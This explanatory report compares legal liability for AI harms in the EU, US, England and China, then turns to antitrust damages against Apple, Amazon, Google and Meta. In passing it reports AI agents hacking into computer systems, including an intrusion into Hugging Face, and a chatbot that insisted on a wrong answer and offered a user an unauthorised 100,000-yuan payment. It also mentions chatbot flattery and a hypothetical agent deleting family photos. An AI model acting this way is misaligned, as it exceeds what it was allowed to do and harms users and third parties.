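A manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The company's own ignorance is not enough. A developer could hardly use this defence for an AI system's flattery, which researchers had documented years earlier, but it might succeed for a kind of behaviour that no one had seen before. Countries may opt out of the defence. Finland's draft law does so, while Germany's keeps the defence, so a developer could be liable for the same unforeseen failure in Finland but not in Germany.

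A contract can't exclude liability under the directive, so the company's terms of use would not stop Anna from claiming damages. Her own carelessness could reduce her damages, but a third party's fault could not. If a robber used a chatbot to plan an attack and the victim could prove that the chatbot was defective, the robber's fault would not reduce the damages the developer owed.

The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. Anna's anorexia qualifies, and so would a diagnosed depression like the one K.G.M. blamed on Instagram, but weeks of distress without a diagnosis would not. The directive also covers damage to property and the destruction of data that the victim does not use for work. If an AI agent wiped a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. According to Jones Day, the new rules abolish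 the €500 threshold for property claims and the caps on damages for personal injury.

Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves give someone a claim under the directive, so Sebastian Heyneman could not use it to recover the sponsorship fee that his agent agreed to in Davos. A company can't claim at all, because only natural persons have that right.

An American claimant with Anna's injury has more to prove. In most states she must show carelessness, or else persuade the court that software is a product and usually offer a reasonable alternative design. But she might win much more. Half of K.G.M.'s $6 million was punitive damages, which the directive does not provide, and the amount Anna gets for pain and suffering will depend on national law. American lawyers also commonly work for a share of the award, while in much of Europe a claimant who loses has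 to pay some of the other side's costs. The directive may therefore lead to fewer lawsuits than American law, even though its requirements are easier to meet.

### Which countries are ready

Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's survey found that three countries had adopted their laws: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Another twelve had prepared drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

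Victims can lose their claim if their country is late in passing a law to implement the directive. EU law doesn't let one private party enforce a directive directly against another, so if Anna's country had no new law, she would have to rely on the old one. Judges would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allowed. If that failed, she might be able to sue her government for the delay, though that is a poor substitute for suing the company.

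The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but a correction made the date a day earlier to match the deadline. Older products stay under the old rules. According to Jones Day, a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, so a chatbot launched in 2022 may soon be covered if its developer keeps replacing the model.

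### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a second directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped people whose losses the first directive does not cover, and applied to deployers as well as developers.

Suppose a property agency carelessly feeds the wrong data to the AI system it uses to value homes, and Karim sells his flat for €40,000 less than it is worth. Under the Product Liability Directive he gets nothing, because his loss is purely financial. Under national law he may have a claim if he can prove that the agency was careless and that this caused the low valuation. The second is hard to prove if nobody can explain how the system reached its figure. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let a court presume this causal link once Karim proved the agency's fault and showed that it had probably influenced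 the output and that the output caused his loss. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment tools, courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal was modest, since it would not have changed what counts as fault or which losses national law compensates. Critics still argued that it duplicated the AI Act and the new product rules, and it made little progress among member states. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The announcement came in the same week that US vice-president JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake.

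Other EU laws already fill part of the gap it left for discrimination claims. Once a job applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, though a rejected applicant may struggle to get those facts from an AI system. People with purely financial losses have no such help, and their chances of winning a claim depend on which of 27 national laws applies.

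### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI. Its definition of harm is much broader than the EU's and includes financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and distortion of someone's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The bill would recognise Karim's loss, as well as that of someone whom a chatbot falsely accused of a crime.

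A claimant could establish a developer's liability in four ways:

1. The developer failed to take reasonable care over the design.
2. It failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
3. It made an express promise about the system, and the system did not live up to it.
4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse, however careful the developer had been.

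Under each of them, she would also have to show that the failure or defect caused her harm. If she claimed that the design was careless, she would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill counts the choice of training data, and unexpected skills and behaviours that appear in the system, as part of the design. A developer would therefore find it hard to argue that it never designed a behaviour that emerged in training.

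The bill requires claimants to show an alternative design under the first route but does not expressly require it under the fourth. A claimant could therefore try to bring a design claim under the fourth route to avoid having to show either an alternative design or carelessness. A court might not allow this, since it would leave the first route with little purpose. Congress should settle the question before passing the bill, because the answer determines whether developers face something close to negligence or true strict liability.

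In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. Developers would not have to warn of obvious dangers, but courts would presume that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18. A system that violated a safety statute would be defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour.

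The bill would give deployers lighter duties than developers. A hospital that licensed a diagnostic tool would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the tool or intentionally misused it in a way that caused the harm. Careless use would not be enough, though a patient could still sue the hospital for negligence under state law. A deployer would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would give deployers a reason to avoid developers that might not survive a lawsuit. It could also make American companies wary of Chinese open-weight models, even though foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States before offering their systems there.

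Under the bill, individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court. Only the US attorney general could seek civil penalties, and the bill sets no amount for them. Terms of use could not waive a user's rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability. This would probably defeat clauses that force users into arbitration. California failed to do that by state law in *Concepcion*, but Congress can make exceptions to its own arbitration statute. The Supreme Court has asked for clear wording when Congress does so, and the bill doesn't mention arbitration by name.

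The AI LEAD Act would leave state laws in place unless they conflicted with it, and states could pass stronger protections. The bill would therefore set a minimum, unlike the federal proposals to override state AI laws. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. That would help families who have already been harmed, but it can't make past designs safer, and companies could fairly object that they hadn't known the rules in advance.

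The bill doesn't mention Section 230. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a recommendation algorithm, so courts would have to decide whether someone injured by a feed could rely on the bill. The bill also says it regulates products without affecting speech, but that statement would not bind a court applying the First Amendment.

### Agents that hack

In autumn 2026 senators debated liability for AI agents that hack into computer systems, a danger that the AI LEAD Act doesn't specifically address. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires proof of intent. At a hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that this standard was written for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The hacking law lets some victims sue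 for damages, but it expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's main provisions. People who operate an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face both kinds of liability if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

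Almost any capable coding agent can find and exploit security flaws, so its developer should know that it can hack. In practice, a developer's liability would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is the ordinary negligence standard. That standard is sensible for damages, where an insurer can pay for a jury's mistake, but it is a low bar for a prison sentence, especially while nobody agrees on which safeguards are enough.

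Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident leads to death or serious physical injury, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Representative Lori Trahan went further in October with a draft called the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. It would also hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, which fits the economic case for strict liability towards bystanders.

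The Trump administration also says that it favours liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Gabriel Weil disagrees, warning that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable. In March the administration also asked Congress to restrict developers' liability for other people's crimes, which is hard to reconcile with its stated support for liability.

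Other senators focused on preventing AI catastrophes rather than compensating victims. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were preparing a bill that *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described as the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. Negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The secretary could use this power before anyone was hurt, but it would not in itself give victims the right to sue. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

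A narrower bill, the GUARD Act, has advanced further. It would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office.

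Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Any of these bills not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Durbin is retiring, and Hawley will lose the chairmanship that let him call the September hearing, because the majority party chairs the committees. Strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

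### England and China

England has so far relied on its existing law. Early in 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on harm from AI. It concluded that existing private law can deal with such harm without special rules. Responsibility falls on the people and companies that build and use an AI system, mainly under contract and negligence law.

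The statement isn't binding, and it covers less than its conclusion suggests. A court can always apply negligence to a new technology, but the victim may still lose because she can't inspect the model. English law has no equivalent of the EU's new presumptions. Its strict product liability comes from a 1987 statute based on the old EU directive, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software sold without a physical object. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing the statute in 2025.

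A Chinese court rejected strict liability for a chatbot in a ruling that became public in January 2026. A man surnamed Liang asked the chatbot about a university's campuses and received a wrong answer. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the offer did not bind the company, because an AI system can't form a legal intention and the company had not authorised it to make promises.

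The court treated the chatbot as a service and required proof of fault. It reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use to test its quality against, that its answers are not usually very dangerous, and that developers can't fully predict or control them. The company had displayed warnings and used accepted methods to improve accuracy, and Liang had not proved any loss. He would probably have lost under the EU directive as well, because a wrong answer about a campus doesn't injure anyone. The court's reasons are much less convincing for a companion chatbot sold to teenagers, which has a specific use and can do serious harm.

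The table compares what each side must prove under these rules. It leaves out Trahan's CLAIM Act, which is still a draft.

| Rule | Claimant must prove | Company must prove to avoid paying | Purely financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence | Carelessness, cause and injury | Nothing, unless it blames the claimant | Rarely |
| US strict product liability | That software is a product, a defect (often with a safer design), cause and injury | Usually nothing; in California, sometimes that the design's benefits outweigh its risks | No |
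| EU Product Liability Directive | Defect, cause and a listed type of damage, with help from presumptions | That a presumption is wrong or a defence applies | No |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Fault, its probable influence on the output, and loss from the output | That its fault did not cause the output | If national law allows |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | One of the four grounds, cause and harm | Nothing in most cases; that a danger was obvious to a minor | Yes |
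| AI Agent Accountability Act (bill), for developers | Missing safeguards, actual or expected knowledge that the agent could hack, and resulting damage | Nothing specified | Yes, from hacking |
| English negligence | Duty, carelessness, cause and damage | Nothing, unless it blames the claimant | Rarely |
| Chinese ruling | Fault, cause and loss | Nothing, though evidence of precautions helps | Sometimes |

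## Damages for consumers overcharged by dominant companies

Antitrust law compensates people who paid too much because a company illegally restricted competition. Negligence and product liability rarely compensate people for purely financial losses like this.

Suppose competition would keep the price of an AI writing assistant at $10 a month, which just covers its cost, and a million people would subscribe. A company that has illegally shut out its rivals charges $12 instead, and 200,000 of those people don't subscribe. The other 800,000 each pay a $2 overcharge, so $1.6 million a month moves from customers to the company. If the 200,000 valued the assistant at $11 a month on average, they lose an average of $1 of benefit each. Economists call this $200,000 a month a deadweight loss because nobody gains it.

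When a dominant company overcharges its customers, it gains what they lose, whereas a company that causes an injury rarely profits from it. Damages that only compensate the overcharged customers therefore take back the company's gain and no more. People who were priced out of buying almost never recover anything, because they have no receipt to show what they would have bought.

### Market power and its abuse

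Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing so many customers that the higher prices become unprofitable. A company can acquire a lot of it legally. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the US Supreme Court distinguished wilfully acquiring or maintaining a monopoly from growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". In the United States, a lawful monopolist may also charge whatever its customers will pay.

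Antitrust law forbids rivals from forming a cartel to fix prices, even if none of them is dominant. It also forbids a dominant company from shutting out competitors by means other than offering a better deal, for example with contracts that stop suppliers from dealing with anyone else. British and EU law can also treat an excessive price as an abuse.

In *Kent v Apple*, Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London, sued on behalf of about 36 million British iPhone and iPad users, claiming that Apple had excluded competitors and charged excessive prices. Apple required developers to distribute their apps through its App Store and use its payment system, and charged them a headline commission of 30%. In October 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court in London, ruled against Apple on both claims. It found that Apple had near-absolute market power and that its restrictions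 went further than security and privacy required.

Apple argued that it has to compete with other phone makers. That matters when someone is choosing a phone, but few people would replace an $800 phone to save a dollar on an app. In the United States, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers defined the market differently in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2021), as mobile game transactions on all phones, and held that Epic had not proved that Apple was a monopolist. The two courts considered much the same App Store, so a court's market definition can decide the case.

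### From a commission to a consumer's loss

After proving illegal conduct, a claimant must estimate what the price would have been without it. She can use prices from before the conduct began, prices in a similar market with more competition, or the company's costs plus a reasonable profit. Each method can be disputed, since no two markets are identical and costs change over time. The tribunal compared Apple's commission with those of Steam, the Microsoft Store and the Epic Games Store. It put the competitive rate at 17.5% for distributing apps and 10% for handling payments inside them.

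For a $10 app, the calculation goes like this:

1. Apple's 30% commission is $3.00.
2. A competitive commission of 17.5% would be $1.75.
3. The developer therefore pays $1.25 too much.
4. The tribunal found that developers passed on half of the overcharge to users, so the buyer loses 62.5 cents, or about 63 cents.
5. Someone who bought 100 such apps would have lost $62.50.

For a $10 in-app purchase, the competitive commission and the buyer's loss would each be $1.00. US federal law triples antitrust damages, so the 63 cents would become $1.88.

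The pass-on rate is probably the weakest number in the calculation. If an extra copy of an app costs its developer nothing, the developer earns the most by choosing the price that brings in the most revenue, whether it keeps 70% of that revenue under Apple's commission or 82.5% under the competitive one. A lower commission would then give it no reason to charge less, and the pass-on rate would be zero. Real developers do have costs for each user, such as servers and customer support, and a lower commission might also attract new developers who compete on price. The rate is therefore probably above zero, but this reasoning doesn't show that it is 50%.

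English judges accept rough estimates of loss because a wrongdoer could otherwise escape payment whenever the exact loss could not be known. Lord Shaw called this "the practice of the broad axe" in 1914. The approach seems reasonable for Apple's users, though an error of ten percentage points in the pass-on rate would change total damages by a fifth.

The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled for Dr Kent in a collective claim against Apple over its App Store. Hausfeld, the law firm that represents Kent, puts users' losses at about £1.5 billion, an average of £42 each (*CAT rules unanimously in favour of Dr Kent against Apple's App Store*). With simple interest at 8% a year, £1 overpaid ten years ago would become £1.80. This was the first award of damages in UK collective proceedings, according to Macfarlanes' *Competition Appeal Tribunal makes first damages award under collective proceedings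 regime*. The first two collective claims to reach trial had failed. Apple said it would appeal.

Developers want the rest of the overcharge. In June 2026 the tribunal refused to throw out their £785 million claim against Apple and said it might be "unusually strong" (Law360's *Apple Loses Bid To Decertify £785M App Store Class Action*). Google settled a similar claim by British developers for £260 million, which Law360's *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim* described as a record. In October Google went on trial in London over another claim, for more than £1 billion, about the market for Android apps (Law360's *Google Accused Of Restricting App Market At £1B Trial*).

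### Buyers further down the chain

US federal law mostly avoids dividing an overcharge between developers and users. In *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), the state of Illinois had paid for buildings made with concrete blocks and accused the block makers of fixing prices. The makers had sold the blocks to masons, who worked for the builders the state hired. The Supreme Court held that only direct buyers could claim damages, so the state couldn't. Under an earlier case, *Hanover Shoe* (1968), a direct buyer can generally recover the whole overcharge even if it passed the cost on.

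The Court wanted to spare judges from tracing an overcharge through several sales, and to stop two buyers from collecting damages for the same loss. It also thought direct buyers would be more likely to sue if they didn't have to share the award. But a direct buyer may depend on the company it would sue, and it has lost little if it passed the whole overcharge on to its own customers. A shopper at the end of the chain can bear most of the loss and still have no federal claim for damages.

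In *Apple v. Pepper* (2019), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that iPhone owners are direct buyers and can sue Apple, because they pay Apple for their apps. The Court rejected Apple's argument that developers were its direct customers because they set the prices of their apps and paid the commission. The table shows what the ruling means for the $10 app.

| Rule | The developer can recover | The buyer can recover |
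|---|---|---|
| UK: each recovers its own loss | $0.63 | $0.63 |
| US federal law, if the developer is the direct buyer | $3.75 | $0 |
| US federal law, if the user is the direct buyer, as in *Pepper* | $1.88, by suing separately for lost profit | $1.88 |

The dissenting judges pointed out that Apple could get around the ruling by changing its contracts. If users paid the developers, who then sent Apple its commission, the users would no longer be Apple's direct buyers, even though everyone would pay the same amount. This is a good argument against letting a claim depend on who takes the payment. More than half of the states reduce the problem by allowing indirect buyers to sue under state law.

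### Millions of buyers in one case

A consumer overcharged by 63 cents won't hire a lawyer and an economist to recover it, so consumers need to sue as a class. An American judge must first certify the class, which means deciding that the members' claims have enough in common for one trial. Economists can usually estimate an average overcharge, but many members of the class may have lost nothing.

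The *Pepper* case, which began in 2011, has run into this problem. Gonzalez Rogers certified the class in 2024 but decertified it in October 2025, after finding that the plaintiffs' model could not reliably show who had suffered a loss. Apple's expert said that the model had treated the lead plaintiff, Robert Pepper, and a "Rob Pepper" with the same address and credit card as two people. Koenig reports in *9th Circ. Takes Up IPhone Buyers' Class Decertification* (2025) that the plaintiffs expected the class to reach 200 million members and called the decision a "death knell". The Ninth Circuit agreed to hear their appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supports Apple in the appeal with its *Brief of Amici Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026).

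Companies have a fair complaint about very large classes. If a judge lets weak claims go forward on behalf of 200 million people, the company may settle because it can't risk losing. But if each member had to prove their own loss, a company could safely overcharge everyone by a dollar.

Two classes suing Amazon have got further. The larger class, in *De Coster v. Amazon*, has about 288 million members who bought from outside sellers on Amazon's Marketplace, and its trial is due to start on 14 June 2027, according to Levine (2026), *Amazon Marketplace Antitrust Lawsuit, Explained*. The Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to appeal the class certification immediately (Perlman (2025), *Amazon Denied Quick Appeal Of Massive Antitrust Class Cert*).

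The plaintiffs say Amazon punishes sellers who charge less on other sites. Suppose a seller needs $85 from each sale, and Amazon's fees come to $15 while a rival's come to $8. The seller could charge $100 on Amazon and $93 on the rival site. But if Amazon notices the lower price, it may stop showing the seller's offer beside the main "buy" button, and the seller would lose many sales. So the seller charges $100 on both sites. The rival then has little reason to cut its fees, because doing so wouldn't lower prices for its customers. As a result, Amazon can keep its own fees high.

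In this example, the rival's customers pay $7 too much although they bought nothing from Amazon. Such customers have a separate case, *Frame-Wilson v. Amazon*, which Judge John Chun certified as a class action in October 2026. *Amazon Price Inflation Lawsuit Gains Class Action Status For eBay, Walmart Buyers* (Morton, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs proposed a class of at least 10 million people. Chun limited it to people who had made at least four qualifying purchases on eBay or two on Walmart's marketplace since March 2016. He presumably wanted to exclude people who had never paid an overcharge. If 60% of eBay purchases included an overcharge, someone with one purchase would have a 40% chance of never having paid one, compared with less than 3% for someone with four unrelated purchases.

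Amazon removed an explicit price-parity rule from its contracts in 2019. It says its software now compares prices with those of a limited group of established retailers, mostly national chains, and not with those of individual sellers. If so, a discount on eBay would seldom trigger the penalty, and the plaintiffs' theory would be much weaker. Amazon also says a seller can get the button back by lowering its price on Amazon. The seller in the example could do so by charging $93, but it would then receive $78 per sale instead of the $85 it needs.

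California is suing over the same practices, and its trial is due in January 2027 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon in Ongoing Price Fixing*, 2026). In Britain, a consumer group can pursue a £6.3 billion claim if it coordinates with two existing cases against Amazon (Law360, *Amazon £6B Price Inflation Class Action Gets Provisional OK*). The first trial in those cases will start on 25 April 2028 (Competition Appeal Tribunal, *Order (Directions)*, 2026).

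### Arbitration and the cost of suing

Future claims against Amazon will be harder to bring. In August 2026 the company told American customers that they must take most disputes to private arbitration and may not bring class actions, as Law360's *Amazon Revives Arbitration Clause, Bars Class Actions* reported. Amazon had dropped an earlier arbitration clause in 2021, after lawyers filed about 75,000 individual claims over its Alexa devices, exposing it to tens of millions of dollars in fees.

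The Supreme Court enforces arbitration clauses that bar class actions, even when an individual claim would cost more to bring than it could recover. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), a restaurant could recover at most $38,549 after trebling, but the economic evidence would have cost at least several hundred thousand dollars. The Court held that the law guarantees a right to pursue a claim even if doing so isn't worth the expense, which leaves a consumer who lost 63 cents with no practical way to recover it.

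British collective claims need outside investors, who pay the costs in return for part of the award. In June 2026 a UK tribunal allowed the consumer group Which? to proceed with a £3 billion claim against Apple over iCloud storage (Claims Journal's *UK Tribunal Gives Go Ahead For $4B Lawsuit Against Apple Over iCloud*, 2026). By October Which? had to drop part of the claim because of funding problems (Law360's *Consumer Group Drops Part Of $3B Apple Claim Over Funding*).

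Even when a claim succeeds, consumers may not collect the money. A British train company made up to £25 million available to settle a claim over ticket prices, but passengers collected only about £216,000. Few people will look for old tickets to claim a few pounds. Apple already has its customers' purchase records and could credit their accounts automatically, so an award in *Kent* could reach far more of the people who were overcharged.

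A rival company can afford to sue alone. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to Idealo, a price-comparison site, and €107 million to Producto, which runs another. Google had favoured its own shopping service in search results, for which the European Commission fined it €2.42 billion in 2017. The Commission's decision bound the German court, so the two companies only had to prove the losses this caused them. Idealo had asked for €3.3 billion. Google said it would appeal. Shoppers who missed cheaper offers received nothing from the award, though it may discourage Google from hiding such offers again.

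### When the price is zero

Facebook is free, so its users can't calculate damages by subtracting a competitive price from the price they paid. A monopolist can still harm users by collecting more data or showing more advertisements than it could if they had alternatives.

*Gormsen v Meta*, a British claim on behalf of more than 46 million Facebook users, tests whether consumers can get damages when a dominant platform demands too much of their data. Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, who represents the users, says Meta abused its dominance by requiring them to hand over data about what they did outside Facebook in order to use it. She mainly argues that Meta would otherwise have paid them for the data. Meta replies that it would never have paid, so users lost nothing.

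Gormsen's alternative is to claim "user damages", the price that the two sides would have agreed if Meta had asked permission first. *Something for nothing* (Ojukwu and Tweddell, 2026) traces the idea to a case about houses that a developer built in breach of a covenant. The neighbouring estate lost no value, but the developer still had to pay what the estate's owner could reasonably have charged for consent. Lord Shaw gave a simpler example in the 1914 case in which he also referred to the broad axe: a man who secretly rides someone else's horse should pay for the ride, even if the exercise did the horse good.

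At a price of £1 per user per month, Meta would owe 46 million users £552 million for each year. The price depends on whether the court imagines Meta bargaining with each user separately or with all of them together. Meta could do without one person's data and would pay very little for it, but all 46 million users acting together could demand a great deal. Meta has objected that a collective bargain would overstate what individuals would have accepted. That seems right if each user could only have bargained alone, though competition from another social network might have got users a better deal than either kind of bargaining.

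No English court has awarded user damages for a breach of competition law. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal refused to rule them out and left the question for trial. Ojukwu and Tweddell think English law is better placed than American law to allow such damages, partly because it forbids a dominant company from imposing exploitative terms. American users instead accuse Facebook of monopolising its market, which they say let it take their data without payment. In June they asked an appeals court to revive their suit, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026).

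AI subscribers pay a price, but their cases raise similar problems. A group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. In September 2026 a judge refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). The users had paid OpenAI, not Microsoft, so calculating their damages would require establishing what OpenAI would have done with cheaper computing. It might have lowered its prices, but it might equally have trained a larger model or reduced its losses.

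The same month, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged slowdown in AI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). An agreement between rivals to hold back better products can harm customers as much as an agreement to raise prices. But to calculate damages, a court would have to value models that nobody has used. If the companies had slowed down for safety, the court might also have to weigh the harm to subscribers against the benefit to people whom the slowdown protected, and antitrust law is poorly suited to that comparison.

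### Three times the loss

The usual argument for trebling damages is that many violations go undetected. Trebling is the 1/p multiplier with p, the chance that a company has to pay, set at one third in every case. It would therefore offset the writing-assistant company's $1.6 million a month if that company's chance of having to pay were one in three.

The chance of detection is uncertain even for secret cartels. Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated that American price-fixers had at most a 13% to 17% chance of being caught in any one year. At 15% a year, a cartel that lasted five years would have a 56% chance of being caught. But the estimate is based on cartels that prosecutors found, and the best-hidden ones may never appear in the data.

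The argument from detection can apply even to conduct that everyone can see, such as Apple's commission, because p is the chance that a company pays rather than the chance that someone notices. *Illinois Brick*, arbitration clauses and decertified classes all reduce the chance that a company pays.

The argument against trebling is that it can deter hard competition. A deep discount may help customers, drive out rivals or do both, and juries can't always tell which. Suppose a lawful discount earns a company $150 million, and there is a 10% chance that a jury will wrongly find that it caused a $1 billion overcharge. The expected cost of that mistake is $100 million with ordinary damages, so the company keeps the discount, but $300 million with treble damages, so customers lose it. Frank Easterbrook argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that such mistakes do lasting harm because other companies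 avoid whatever the court condemned, whereas a monopolist's high prices eventually attract competitors. He was probably too optimistic about markets like app stores, where the monopolist can keep competitors out by contract.

This objection hardly applies to price-fixing, which companies seldom do by accident and which rarely benefits customers. There is a good case for keeping treble damages for secret cartels and using a smaller multiplier for open conduct that may have a legitimate purpose. Congress already limits damages to the actual loss for some registered joint research ventures, and for cartel members that confess and help the victims. But American courts rarely add interest for the years before an antitrust judgment. At 5% a year, $1 overpaid when *Pepper* began in 2011 would be worth about $2.08 today, so ending trebling without adding interest would give those app buyers less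 than half of what they lost.

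## Proposals to stop anti-competitive conduct before consumers lose

Damages often come too late to save the companies that a monopolist shuts out. Idealo won its award in Berlin 17 years after Google began favouring its own shopping service in German search results, and the award didn't revive any rival that had already closed. A monopolist that keeps its market can also pay the damages out of the profits it continues to make there.

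Bruegel (2026), a think tank in Brussels, concludes that the EU and the United States spent more than a decade trying to discipline Google's conduct in search, largely without success. It argues that governments should prevent market power from forming in AI services. The table shows the main ways to do this.

| Rule | Example | Barrier it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on self-preferencing | A search engine can't favour its own hotel service in its results | Customers never see the rival |
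| Limits on defaults | Phones show a list of search engines to choose from | People keep whatever came with the phone |
| Data portability | Users can take their chat history to another app | Leaving means losing years of data |
| Interoperability | Users of a new messaging app can write to friends on WhatsApp | Leaving means losing contact with friends |
| Limits on tying | A company can't require a Gmail account to set up a phone | A monopoly in one market spreads to another |
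| Break-up | A search company has to sell its browser | The owner gains by favouring its own service |

### The Digital Markets Act after two years

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes all of these rules except break-up on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that connect businesses with their customers. By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven companies, with 23 services between them. A gatekeeper has six months to comply. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone paid too much or define a market, so it avoids the dispute over market definition that led British and American courts to different conclusions about Apple's App Store.

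The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) found that the DMA had already made digital markets fairer. The evidence in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) is more mixed:

- **Browsers.** After Apple had to show iPhone users a list of browsers, Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. Aloha, a much smaller browser, reported 250% more new users. Such growth is easier from a small base.
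- **Personal data.** At some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refused to let the company combine their data across services.
- **Portability.** Thousands of people had used the new tools, in a union of about 450 million, and around 40 outside companies had connected to them.
- **Interoperability.** Apple had released new features in response to 22 requests from other companies. Google had received more than 50 requests and released none. Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, had connected their messaging apps to WhatsApp.
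- **Search data.** Google offered its rivals a licence to some of its data, but there was no meaningful uptake.

These figures measure how many people used the new options, not whether they paid less or got better products.

Some rules have also hurt businesses they were supposed to help. After Google removed links to some of its own travel services, small hotels reported that web traffic or direct sales had fallen by 20% to 30%. Trade groups complain that the change favoured booking sites, some of which are also gatekeepers. The Commission hasn't endorsed Google's design and thinks a better one could serve hotels, booking sites and users.

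Critics disagree about whether the DMA does too much or too little. In *The EU’s Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, Howell (2026) objects to the Commission's assessment of its own work. The objection is reasonable because the Commission also enforces the law. EDRi's *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* says that enforcement is opaque and that the Commission's president reportedly delayed a billion-euro fine against Google. By April 2026, seven investigations had produced two fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

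Gatekeepers also argue that they will invest less if they must share each new feature with competitors. Apple has delayed or withheld some features in Europe, blaming the DMA. This harms European users, though Apple also has an interest in making the law unpopular.

### Google in Britain and the United States

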